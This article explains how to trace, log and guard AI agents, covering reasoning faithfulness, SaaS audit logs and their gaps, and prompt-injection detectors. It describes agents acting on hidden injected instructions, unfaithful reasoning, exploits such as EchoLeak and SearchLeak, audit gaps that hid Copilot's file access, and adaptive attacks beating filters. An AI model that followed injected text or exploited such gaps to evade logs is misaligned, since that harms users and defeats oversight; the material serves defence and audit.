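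The differences are clearest when the shop's support agent runs on the shop's own server and, besides issuing the refund, writes a script that will export the day's complaints at midnight.

| What happened | Inside the code | Operating system | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model received the customer's email | Yes, with content switched on | Yes, if it can read the encryption library in use | Yes, if model traffic passes through |
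| The agent asked for a £180 refund | Yes, with arguments switched on | Yes, in the model's reply | Yes, in the model's reply |
| The agent wrote the script | The tool call | The tool call and the file | The tool call |
| The script ran at midnight | No | Not linked by AgentSight; linked by AgentLoupe | Only network requests that pass through |
| The payments product moved the money | Only the reply it sent | Only the reply it sent | Only the reply it sent |

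Recording in the code is the natural starting point for agents that a company writes itself, because it gives the clearest account of each step. Operating-system recording is worth adding where agents can run commands, but a customer cannot install it on a SaaS vendor's machines. None of the three methods can confirm that the money moved, so that evidence has to come from the payments product's own log.

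### Reasoning as evidence

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they act, but that reasoning may not explain the action. An investigator who finds "the machine arrived broken, so the customer qualifies for a full refund" just before the `issue_refund` call might take it as the explanation.

There is a good argument for recording the model's reasoning in the trace. The model generates each piece of text from all the text before it, so the reasoning affects the tool call that follows. On a task with many steps, a model may need to write down intermediate results to get the answer at all. *Lie to Me* (2026) adds some experimental support, citing a comparison in which three reasoning models (QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1) gave substantially more faithful accounts than models not trained to reason. The comparison used only one kind of hint, and all three models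 are now old.

A common way to test faithfulness is to ask a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favours answer B. If the hint changes the model's answer to B, faithful reasoning should mention it. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which models mentioned the hints they had used in fewer than 20 per cent of cases. *Lie to Me* cites a study that found frequent unfaithfulness in ordinary use, without planted hints.

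The two sides partly disagree about what "faithful" means. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues the position in its title, and it cites a reply arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An account can indeed be true and still leave something out, but the omitted part may be what matters to an investigator. If a hidden line in the customer's email redirected the refund, reasoning that discusses only the broken machine is accurate but doesn't help explain the redirection.

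*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that faithfulness varies with where and how a cue reaches the model. An agent can receive a cue in its instructions, an email or a tool result, so results from a test that puts every cue in the user's question may not apply to cues from these other sources.

An agent's reasoning can also conflict with what it does next. *Mind the GAP* looks for cases in which an agent's reasoning names a risk but the agent still makes the forbidden tool call. Someone reading only the reasoning might conclude that the agent didn't make the call. An investigator should therefore use the tool calls and their results to establish what happened, and the reasoning for ideas about why.

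The shop can then test those ideas. If it suspects a hidden line in the email, it can run the same model call 20 times with the line and 20 times without it, using a dummy payments tool. If the agent sends the money to the wrong account 17 times with the line and never without it, the line caused the error, whatever reasoning the agent gave. The test needs repeated runs because a model can respond differently to the same prompt.

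The test works only if the shop recorded the full prompt, the settings and the exact model that answered. That model can differ from the one requested because providers direct a general name to dated versions. OpenTelemetry recommends but doesn't require recording the model that answered, and recording the prompt is opt-in. The shop also can't record the model's reasoning if the provider hides it.

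### How much to keep, and who may read it

Recording every step gives a company more evidence for investigations, but it also creates a large store of private messages. The company can make the store smaller by sampling, which keeps only some traces, and less sensitive by redaction, which removes names, card numbers and similar details. Both discard evidence, so it makes sense to decide on them together.

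Suppose a company's agents handle 10,000 tasks a day, 400 of the tasks include a refund, and 5 of those refunds are fraudulent. Suppose also that a trace without message content takes up 20 KB. The XPerf study found an average trace size of 4.6 MB per request, with the largest at 27.46 MB. At the study's average size, the company would produce 46 GB of traces a day.

| What the company keeps | Storage per day | Fraudulent refunds on record | Tasks with stored messages |
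|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 46 GB | All 5, with content | 10,000 |
| A random 10% of traces | 4.6 GB | 0.5 on average, with content | 1,000 |
| All spans, no content | 0.2 GB | All 5, without content | 0 |
| All spans, and content for refunds | 2.0 GB | All 5, with content | 400 |

Random sampling has a 59 per cent chance (0.9 to the fifth power) of missing all five frauds. It works well for measuring typical delays, where one trace is as good as another, but an investigator needs a particular trace. Keeping all the spans, with content only for refunds, takes less than half as much space and records every fraud.

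It has drawbacks too. The company can't tell at the start of a task whether the agent will issue a refund, so it has to hold the content until the task ends and then decide whether to keep it. The company also has no messages from the other 9,600 tasks, and the agent may have given a customer's address to a stranger in one of them. A small random sample of those tasks would help the company estimate how often this happens, though it would probably miss any single case.

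Storage cost may matter less than it first appears. At an assumed price of 50p per gigabyte, keeping everything costs about £690 a month. The average also comes from a benchmark that includes heavy research agents. The refund in the span tree contains about 10,900 tokens, or some 45 KB of text, roughly a hundredth of the average. For a company whose agents handle tasks like this refund, privacy is a stronger reason than cost to keep less data.

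Redaction is difficult because the same detail can be both private information and evidence. A filter that removes bank account numbers will also remove the attacker's account number from the hidden line. A better filter replaces each number with a code generated with a secret key, so that the same account always gets the same code. An investigator can then see that twelve refunds went to one account without seeing the account number. The filter has to run before the data leaves the agent's process, or an unredacted copy may already be in another log. OpenTelemetry's specification allows a step at that point to change the content or send it to separate storage.

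Traces also record what employees do. If Priya's assistant works with delegated access, its traces show when she started work, what she asked and how often she asked again. She may have used it to draft a complaint about her manager. Recording at the operating system level on a laptop could also capture her private conversations with a model. The company should tell employees what it records, and keep message content where their managers can't open it. It can require a stated reason and a second person's approval before anyone reads that content, and log each time someone does.

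How long to keep the content depends on how long it takes people to notice problems. If the shop deletes messages after a week and the customer complains a month later, only span names and times will be left. The shop could keep the content of refund tasks for as long as customers can dispute a payment, and delete the content of ordinary questions within days.

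## Audit logs in business software and what they miss

The trace of the £180 refund contains the payments product's reply, but only the payments product can record that it moved the money. It does so in an audit log, which a system keeps as evidence of who did what in it. Engineers can use the trace to help explain an action, but whoever runs the agent writes the trace and can leave parts out or switch it off. The payments product writes the audit log, and the agent should have no way to alter it. The log should be enough to convince someone who trusts neither the agent nor its owner that the action took place.

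The audit log is usually the less detailed of the two. It might show that the support agent's account refunded £180 at 10:43, but not the email that led to the refund.

When an agent comes built into a SaaS product, the two records are less independent, because the vendor writes both.

### What Microsoft 365 records

Suppose Priya asks Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft 365, to summarise a pricing document. If her company has auditing enabled, the product writes a record automatically. These are the main fields that Microsoft documents:

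| Field | What it holds for Priya's request |
|---|---|
| RecordType | `CopilotInteraction`, because Microsoft makes the assistant |
| AppHost | Where she was working, such as Word or Teams |
| AgentId, AgentName, AgentVersion | Which agent answered, if she used one |
| AccessedResources | Each file or email Copilot used, its sensitivity label, and whether Copilot read, created or modified it |
| Messages | An identifier for her prompt and each reply, and a flag for attempts to talk the model out of its rules |
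| ModelTransparencyDetails | The model's name, version and provider |

The record also identifies Priya and gives the time. For each file, it can show whether a policy blocked access and whether Microsoft detected a prompt injection in the file. An investigator can therefore trace a suspicious instruction to a particular document.

The Messages field holds identifiers, not the text of the conversation. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes two ways for an investigator to get the text, from the compliance records in the user's mailbox or through a programming interface for Copilot's history.

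A search for `FileAccessed` events alone will also miss everything Copilot read. The log gets a `FileAccessed` entry when Priya opens the document herself, but only a `CopilotInteraction` record when Copilot opens it for her, as Zack Korman explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*. Korman considers this correct, since Priya never opened the file.

The two kinds of entry can also expire at different times. For users with Microsoft's E5 licence, SharePoint and OneDrive records last a year by default, according to Microsoft's *Audit log retention policies*. That default doesn't cover Copilot, so its records last 180 days unless the company sets a longer period. Seven months later, the log could still show which colleagues opened the pricing document themselves, but not which ones read it through Copilot.

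### How three other vendors compare

In Google Workspace, it can be hard to tell an agent's actions from a person's. Workspace Studio lets employees build agents called flows without writing code. Studio's log records each run and step, including steps blocked by company policy. But when a flow edits a file or sends an email, the Drive or Gmail log lists the flow's owner as the actor, according to Google's *Workspace Studio log events*.

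In August, Google began adding a flow identifier to those entries. Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026) says the change applies only to newly created flows for now, with older ones to follow. Until then, an entry without an identifier could come from a person or from an old flow. The field for human approval is also ambiguous. It shows "True" if the user approved the action and is otherwise blank, so a blank doesn't show whether the user was asked.

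Google has added logging for its assistant, Gemini, one product at a time. Since 2024, the Drive log has recorded each file that Gemini reads (Google, 2024). Google added the equivalent for email over a year later (*Updates to Gmail log events*, 2025). A separate log of Gemini's use records the feature and the application, such as a file summary in Docs, but not the prompt or the file's name (Google, *Gemini in Workspace Apps Activity Events*). An investigator therefore has to match that log to Drive's by user and time.

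ServiceNow, which companies use to handle internal requests, keeps much more text. According to ServiceNow's *Generative AI Controller tables*, its log records the final prompt, the response, any edits the user made to the response, the model and the person who started the task. In October 2025, someone replying to mouradhadj (2025) on ServiceNow's forum said that only ServiceNow's own staff could open the log. A patch in the Zurich version gave customers' administrators access, except to HR records, according to ServiceNow's *Generative AI Controller release notes*. Logging is on by default, but administrators can turn it off.

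Salesforce stores the evidence in several places. Its event log records the actions an agent calls, and Salesforce's *Invocable Action Event Type* includes a field naming the agent action responsible. Prompts and responses are stored in separate tables, along with safety scores and user feedback, as Bhonsle (2024) describes in *The Einstein Audit and Feedback Data Model in Data Cloud*. An administrator has to turn on data collection for these tables. According to Salesforce's *Close the Agentforce Usage Visibility Gap With the AI Usage Data Model*, only new events are captured, so a company that turns it on after an incident will have no record of the incident there.

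The next table compares how long the records last and what they cost. It uses the sources above, along with Google's *Data retention and lag times*, Salesforce's *Access and use your event log files*, and ServiceNow's *Generative AI Controller release notes* (2026) and *Reference for Generative AI Controller* (2025).

| Record | Usual retention | Extra charges | Keeping it longer |
|---|---|---|---|
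| Microsoft 365, Microsoft's own agents | 180 days | None | Up to 1 year with E5; up to 10 with a further add-on |
| Microsoft 365, other vendors' AI applications | 180 days | A charge per record | Not specified separately |
| Salesforce event log | 24 hours, for selected events | Paid add-on for 50 or more event types | Up to 1 year with the add-on |
| ServiceNow generative AI log | 180 days, previously 30 | Part of its Now Assist products | Copy the data to another table |
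| Google Workspace logs for Gemini and Studio | 6 months | Some search tools need a higher edition | Export the data; administrators can't extend the period |

Salesforce's prompt and response data requires Data 360, the company's data platform, and collecting and storing it uses paid credits, according to Tableau, a Salesforce product. Salesforce's *Your Agents Are Getting More Capable. Is Your Observability Tooling Keeping Up?* has since announced that the company no longer charges credits for session traces and their dashboards. It doesn't specifically mention prompt and response data, so buyers should ask whether that still uses credits.

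The 24-hour default would be the most serious limit for the shop, because its customer complained a month after the refund. With a standard Salesforce licence, the event log would no longer have been available by then.

### Two gaps in Microsoft's logs

On 4 July 2025, Korman was testing a Pistachio product that relies on Microsoft's audit log and noticed that Copilot sometimes used a file to answer a question without the log recording it. This could happen by chance, but Korman found that a user could also cause it deliberately, with any file.

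Korman describes the log as empty, whereas Office 365 for IT Pros describes a record without the file's name. In either case, someone searching the log for that file would have found no sign that Copilot had used it.

Korman reported the problem to Microsoft immediately, and Microsoft scheduled the full fix for 17 August. Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity had already found and disclosed the gap about a year earlier. After the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros repeated the test, and the record listed the files.

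Microsoft rated the flaw "important" but told Korman on 14 August that it had no plans to inform customers. It also declined to issue a CVE, the public identifier for a known security flaw, because customers didn't need to install anything. That reasoning makes sense for a software update, but the fix could not restore the missing log entries, so a company that had cleared an employee based on the log had reason to look again. Korman's claim that most Copilot customers' logs are probably wrong is hard to assess because Pistachio published no figures on how often the gap occurred by chance.

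The second case concerns Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, where the log was missing some changes to the agents themselves. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that its researchers noticed the problem while investigating something else. They created a new agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it. When they checked the log 24 hours later, four types of event on Microsoft's documented list were missing.

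| Change to the agent | September 2025 | October 2025, after the repair | As of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to sign in to use it | Missing | Logged | Inconsistent |
| Whether it logs its conversations in App Insights | Missing | Logged | Inconsistent |
| Whom it is shared with | Missing | Logged | No new fault reported |
| Publishing a new version | Missing | Logged | No new fault reported |

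Datadog first saw the gap on 29 August 2025 and can't tell when it began. Microsoft reproduced it and fixed it by 5 October. In November, Datadog found two of the events missing again. By January, one of the two appeared intermittently, and on 2 March 2026 Microsoft replied that its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. The first gap is well established because Microsoft reproduced it, while the evidence for the second comes only from Datadog. Datadog sells alerts that depend on these events, but any customer can repeat its test.

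Losing the two inconsistent events is particularly bad because they would show that someone had opened an agent to anonymous users or turned off its conversation log. Copilot's interaction records wouldn't fill the gap, because Microsoft writes them only for signed-in users.

Datadog had also reported a fifth event. Microsoft replied that this one was working as intended and changed the documentation. A customer who checks a log against the vendor's list should therefore keep a dated copy of it.

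### When the log is empty

An auditor's search for anyone who used Copilot to read the payroll file in June may find nothing for several reasons. Nobody may have done it, the records may have expired, the auditor may have searched only for `FileAccessed`, or the product may have failed to write the entry, as it did for Korman.

Some vendors acknowledge that their logs may be incomplete. Google warns that its logs may omit events in rare cases. Salesforce's *Using Event Monitoring* states that its event files are not a system of record for user activity and may have gaps after an outage or a move between data centres. Salesforce creates a file for an event type only if at least one event of that type occurred during the day or hour, so a missing file can mean either that no such events occurred or that the data was lost.

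A company can use planted test actions to tell whether a log is empty because nothing happened or because logging failed. For example, a test account could ask Copilot to read a dummy file every morning. A working log would then contain at least one entry a day, so an empty day would mean that something had failed. The company has to wait for the log to update before checking it. Most Google logs update within minutes, but Salesforce produces its daily files no earlier than the day after the event, and some files take up to three days.

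Planted actions can also measure how complete a log is. If a company plants 200 actions and finds 196 of them in the log, the log recorded 98 per cent. A perfect score doesn't prove that the log is complete, because a log that misses 5 per cent of events still has a 4.6 per cent chance (0.95 to the 60th power) of recording all 60 of 60 planted actions. To rule out a 1 per cent miss rate with similar confidence, the company needs about 300 planted actions without a miss.

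The auditor can use the result to judge how much the empty search shows. Suppose other evidence puts the chance that someone used Copilot on the payroll file at 50 per cent. If the log misses a fraction *m* of such events, the empty search changes that chance to *m*/(1 + *m*). With a miss rate of 2 per cent, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. With a miss rate of 40 per cent, it falls only to about 29 per cent. If the log never records that type of event, the empty search is worthless because the chance stays at 50 per cent.

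This calculation assumes that the planted actions resemble the real one. In June 2025, three hundred ordinary requests could all have appeared in Microsoft's log while the gap Korman found remained open, because the gap affected only some requests, and someone hiding their tracks will look for those. The company should therefore vary the wording, the application and the type of file, test administrative changes as well as reading, and repeat each test. If a log records an event half the time, a single test has a 50 per cent chance of missing the fault, but five tests have a 3 per cent chance. Vendors change their products without notice, so the tests need to continue after the first pass. Datadog found the November fault only because it tested again after the repair.

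Checking a log against a second record can expose gaps that planted actions miss. Each successful `issue_refund` span in the shop's trace should match one refund in the payments log. If either has no match, one of the records is incomplete or wrong.

### Protecting the entries that exist

Even a complete log is poor evidence if someone can edit it afterwards. The simplest protection is append-only storage, which allows new entries but prevents anyone from changing or deleting old ones until a set date. SaaS logs vary in how close they come to this. Administrators can't delete Google's log data at all. In Salesforce, they can't alter a row, but they can delete the whole file that contains it, which helps with privacy requests but would also help someone hide an action. ServiceNow's table has columns for who last updated a row and how many times it has changed, so its entries can change after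 they are written.

Append-only storage depends on whoever runs it. A hash chain lets other people check for changes. Each entry's hash, the short code computed from its text, also covers the hash of the entry before. Here is a chain for the refund, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Text | The hash covers | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:42, agent opens the order | Entry 1 | `7c1e` |
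| 2 | 10:43, agent refunds £180 | `7c1e` and entry 2 | `4b90` |
| 3 | 10:44, agent requests collection | `4b90` and entry 3 | `e2a5` |

If an intruder changes £180 to £80, entry 2 produces a different hash, say `d17f`, which doesn't match the stored `4b90`. If the intruder also replaces the stored hash, entry 3 no longer matches, because its hash covered `4b90`. To hide the change, the intruder would have to recalculate every hash from the altered entry to the end of the log.

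Anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate its hashes, so the logging system signs the latest hash with a private key. Others can check the signature with the matching public key but can't produce one. The intruder can calculate a new final hash but can't sign it, as long as the private key is stored somewhere else. Deleting entry 3 is harder to detect, because entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. Someone outside the system needs a copy of the latest signed hash to show that the log once reached `e2a5`.

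If the payments product made the refund but never sent it to the log, the chain would run straight from opening the order to requesting the collection. Every hash would still match, and the signature would be valid. A chain can't contain evidence of an entry that nobody wrote, so it would not have revealed either of Microsoft's gaps. It also preserves false entries in the same way as true ones.

A SaaS customer usually can't add a hash chain inside the vendor's product, but it can export the log every day, chain and sign its own copy, and keep the signing key away from the product's administrators. This protects entries only after export, so an entry altered earlier enters the chain in its altered form. The export also solves the retention problem, although the copy needs its own access rules and deletion date.

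### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires logging for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or decide access to education, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. The high-risk category would normally cover the recruiter's CV-scoring system from the prompt injection example, but not an agent that issues refunds for coffee machines.

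Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it operates. The article specifies minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match. It doesn't require hash chains or a measured level of completeness.

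Article 19 applies to providers, the organisations that develop a system, or have it developed, and supply it or put it into service under their own name. They must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system in their work. A company can unintentionally become a provider, for instance by assigning a general-purpose agent to screen job applicants.

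These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that negotiators for the EU's Parliament and Council agreed on in May 2026, moves the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. Companies should check the dates against the current legal text, since the EU has already moved them once.

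The phrase "under their control" is unclear for rented software. A Google Workspace customer can read and export its logs but can't change how long Google keeps them, and the Act doesn't specify whether that amounts to control. Exporting the logs avoids this question and the problem of default retention periods that may be slightly too short. ServiceNow extended its retention to 180 days "to stay compliant with retention requirements", without naming any law, and Microsoft's default for Copilot is also 180 days. Six calendar months last 181 to 184 days, so a company that relied on either default for a high-risk system could lose its logs up to four days too early.

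## Guardrails that judge what an agent reads and writes

Traces and audit logs help a company work out what an agent did, while a content guardrail runs during the task. It returns a verdict on text entering or leaving the model, and the surrounding program then passes the text, blocks it, removes part of it or alerts someone. In the refund task, it could check the customer's email, the order record from the database or the agent's reply. It judges only text, so it can correctly pass a harmless email and the agent can still refund the wrong order.

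### Four kinds of check

A pattern rule searches for fixed words or formats, such as "ignore previous instructions" or a sixteen-digit card number. It is fast, and anyone can read the rule to see why it matched. It suits card numbers because they have a fixed format. Injections have no fixed format, and *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that pattern matching catches at most 35 to 45 per cent of subtle injections hidden in outside text. Broader patterns catch more but also match ordinary text. In *StepShield* (2026), a test of ways to spot misbehaving agents, static rules caught 86 per cent of the bad cases but also flagged 78 per cent of the harmless ones.

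A trained classifier is a small model that has learned from examples of attacks and harmless text. It gives each text a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which the text counts as an attack. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard and Microsoft's Prompt Shields all work this way. Microsoft tells developers to run its classifier on documents, emails and web pages before the agent's model receives them, and to decide whether to block flagged text or send it to a person.

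A model judge is a second language model with written instructions for assessing the first. Meta's AlignmentCheck uses the user's request and the agent's tool calls so far to assess whether the latest call pursues a goal the user did not set. It doesn't receive the results of those calls, so text hidden in an email can't reach it directly, but it also can't identify the text that caused the problem.

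Data-loss rules check a text's label, not its meaning. A company can label documents "Confidential" and forbid Copilot to process anything with that label. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test with a labelled email about a fictitious Project Bunny. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content.

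| Check | Usual place in the loop | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rule | Before or after the model | One piece of text | Match or no match |
| Classifier | Before the model, on outside text and tool results | One piece of text | A score |
| Model judge | After the model requests a tool call or drafts a reply | The text and some context, such as the user's request | A verdict, often with a reason |
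| Data-loss rule | When the agent fetches a file or email | The item's label | Include or exclude |

A data-loss rule is the most predictable of these, but it protects only what someone has labelled, and it can have bugs. In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised labelled emails from users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite the rule. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) dates the first reports to 21 January. Microsoft notified customers on 3 February and was rolling out a fix a week later. Any customer could have found the fault by sending one labelled message and asking Copilot about it, the same kind of planted test that exposes gaps in an audit log.

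### The same sentence from two senders

Suppose Priya asks her AI agent to handle her email. A supplier writes, "Please forward the invoice to accounts", and the agent does, as she would want. The next day an attacker sends the same sentence with a false invoice. The agent forwards that too, and the accounts team receives the false invoice from a colleague it trusts.

A classifier that receives only the sentence has identical input on both days, so it must return the same score, and blocking the attack means blocking the supplier's message too. For messages like this one, the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate, and training cannot separate them because nothing in the text distinguishes the two cases.

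The agent has the same problem, because it receives instructions and data in the same form, as one prompt. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison calls this the original sin of prompt injection. Telling the model to ignore every request in an email wouldn't solve the problem, because Priya's assistant is supposed to act on some of them.

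Giving the judge more context helps in some cases. If Priya had asked only for a summary, a judge that received her request could flag any forwarding. But she asked the agent to deal with her email, and forwarding an invoice fits that request regardless of who sent the invoice. Comparing the invoice's bank details with those on file would probably show whether it is genuine, but that check is a database lookup and doesn't depend on how the email is worded.

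Microsoft (2025) describes Spotlighting, a technique that tries to show the model which text comes from an outside source. For instance, it can put a special character between all the words of an outside document and instruct the model not to obey any text marked this way. The model still receives the marks and the instruction as text, and may fail to follow them. Microsoft therefore classes Spotlighting as a "probabilistic" defence, which makes an attack less likely to succeed. A "deterministic" defence, such as code that refuses to load images from unknown sites, is meant to guarantee that a particular attack fails.

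### EchoLeak and SearchLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could extract a company's confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee one email. The employee didn't have to click anything. It was enough to ask Copilot an ordinary question later, if Copilot drew on that email for its answer. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, list the content checks that stood in the way:

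- a classifier that looked for injected instructions in incoming text
- a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers
- a content security policy, which limits the sites from which a web page may load images

The attack got past all three checks, of which the classifier was probabilistic and the other two were fixed rules. Each rule failed because it left something uncovered, so a deterministic defence guarantees only what its designers thought to include. The researchers could also work on the checks one at a time, which is a reason not to estimate the combined failure rate by multiplying the separate rates.

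Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and public disclosure followed on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. It worked on a live product, but Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer.

Afterwards Microsoft tightened the filters and, according to Reddy and Gujral, reportedly gave companies options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. In its July 2025 account of its defences, Microsoft goes further and, like the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, aims to limit the harm from injections that succeed. It uses code to block the known routes for sending data out and asks the user to approve certain actions. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* gives developers the same advice and acknowledges drawbacks, including false alarms, delay and more complicated systems.

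A similar flaw came to light a year later. On 15 June 2026, the security firm Varonis disclosed *SearchLeak*, in which one click on a genuine Microsoft link could make Copilot's enterprise search leak emails, meeting details and files. Microsoft checked the output only after Copilot had finished its answer, but the data leaked while the answer was still appearing on screen. Varonis recommends checking text at the moment the browser displays it. A product could also hold back the whole answer until the check finishes, but users would wait longer for the first word.

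Microsoft rated the flaw critical, although it scored a medium 6.5 out of 10 on the industry's standard severity scale. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that Microsoft again fixed the problem on its own servers and found no malicious use. Varonis had already found a similar attack, Reprompt, on the consumer version of Copilot, which Microsoft patched in January 2026. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that another Varonis finding led to a patch in August, though that entry is a short AI-generated summary. Outside researchers found all of these flaws before attackers were known to, which is much of the reason there are no known victims.

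### Results on fixed tests

Most published detection rates come from fixed test sets, whose attacks are written in advance and don't adapt to the guardrail. The broadest recent comparison is *BELLS-O*, by Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), who don't sell a guardrail of their own. It tested 33 systems, though not all of them on prompt injection. The prompt injection tests used 462 attacks and 1,766 harmless prompts.

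| Guardrail | Attacks detected | False alarms | Delay per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 95.6% | 14.4% | 0.21 s |
| PIGuard | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 s |
| gpt-oss-120b as a judge | 69.2% | 2.6% | 2.46 s |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 55–61% (95% interval) | At most 0.5% | 0.03 s |

The best general-purpose model performs well below the two leading specialized ones. The comparison may underrate general-purpose models, because Waibl and colleagues asked them whether a prompt was harmful, not whether it contained an injection. They also did not test agents.

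PIGuard's lead here doesn't carry over to injections that depend on a trigger. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), with thresholds set to allow 1 per cent false alarms, PIGuard caught 40.5 per cent of these injections and Prompt Guard 2 caught 52.7 per cent.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, show that a detector can score well on a test without learning much about attacks. In AgentDojo, a widely used set of agent tasks, five fixed strings appeared in 99.6 per cent of the successful attacks and in none of the harmless runs. A rule that searched for those strings would score almost perfectly but be useless against an attacker who wrote anything else. Abbasi and colleagues also trained detectors on a different benchmark, AgentDrift, and none did better than chance when tested on AgentDojo.

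AlignmentCheck, which had not been trained on either benchmark, did transfer. With Llama 3.3 as the judge, it flagged 90 per cent of AgentDojo's hijacked runs and 17 per cent of the harmless ones. Using Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead cut the false alarms to 4 per cent. On AgentDrift, where some harmless runs are deliberately hard to classify, Claude raised more false alarms than Llama, at 31 per cent against 22 per cent. A buyer therefore can't pick the better judge from one published test, and would do well to run both on a few thousand of the company's own tasks.

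### Attackers who adapt

A real attacker whose email fails can rewrite it and try again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against attacks that adapt in this way. Most of the defences had attack success rates close to zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor failed at about that rate. PIGuard held up better but still let through roughly 70% of attacks. In a separate competition with over 500 participants, people eventually beat every challenge.

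These conditions favoured the attacker because the automated attack received each detector's verdict and confidence score and could make hundreds of attempts. An outsider emailing a company would not normally see those verdicts or scores, but could buy or download many of the same guardrails and test attacks on them first.

Later work also finds that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, but by a smaller margin. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best fixed attack with the best adaptive one for each of several defences. On one small model, the average success rate rose from 22 to 42 per cent. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups for protecting a few planted secrets, and an attacker that learned from its failures eventually defeated eight of them.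 The ninth used ordinary application code to check everything the model wrote, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. But code can search for a known secret much more easily than it can recognise a fraudulent invoice.

Nasr and colleagues also measured how the filters affect an agent's usefulness. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74 per cent on AgentDojo's tasks with no guardrail and 39 per cent with PIGuard. PIGuard's false-alarm rate of 0.3 per cent in the other test did not predict this drop. An agent's tool results are full of text that resembles instructions, and one false alarm partway through can make the whole task fail.

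### Ten harmful calls in a million

Suppose a company's agents make one million tool calls a month, ten of which are harmful. A guardrail checks every call, detects 95 per cent of the harmful ones and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the rest. It catches nine or ten harmful calls but also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alert in a thousand points to a harmful call.

In general, if a fraction *p* of calls is harmful, the guardrail detects a fraction *d* of them and it wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the others, then the share of alerts that are real is

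*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The next table keeps the same guardrail and changes only how common the attacks are.

| Harmful calls in a million | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 20,000 | 19,000 | 9,800 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

Attacks are about as common in published tests as in the top rows of this table. Abbasi and colleagues looked at eleven evaluations of such detectors and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 per cent of the mixed test sets. *StepShield* does calculate the share of alerts that are real, and gets 60 per cent for a judge that detects 95.4 per cent of bad cases and raises false alarms on 5.6 per cent of good ones. It assumes that 8.1 per cent of cases are bad, and calls this realistic. If ten cases in a million were bad, about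 one in 5,900 of the same judge's alerts would be real.

Better detection would hardly help, because a guardrail that caught all ten harmful calls would still raise 10,000 false alarms. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000, and showing that a product achieves this would take around 300,000 harmless test calls with no false alarms. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports several guardrail models with no false alarms on 150 harmless queries. By the paper's calculation, that result is consistent with a true rate of up to 2.4 per cent, which would mean 24,000 false alarms a month for this company.

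The figure of ten harmful calls is an assumption, and few companies could give the real one. False alarms tend to come in clusters. If a supplier's standard email footer sets off the classifier 3,000 times a month, one exception removes all of those false alarms, but an attacker who learned of the exception could copy the footer.

### The case for cheap filters

Supporters of these filters reply that most attackers don't adapt. Someone who sends the same hidden instruction to 50,000 companies won't study each company's guardrail, and a filter that stops that message provides useful protection for very little money. Nasr and colleagues accept this point and describe detectors as a useful but limited part of a broader defence.

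Their results support it for only some filters. With no guardrail, AgentDojo's stock attack succeeded 30 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. PIGuard reduced that to zero, with the loss of usefulness described above, while Prompt Guard reduced it only to 26 per cent. The stock attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a filter. A filter that stops only crude injections adds less as models get better at ignoring them on their own.

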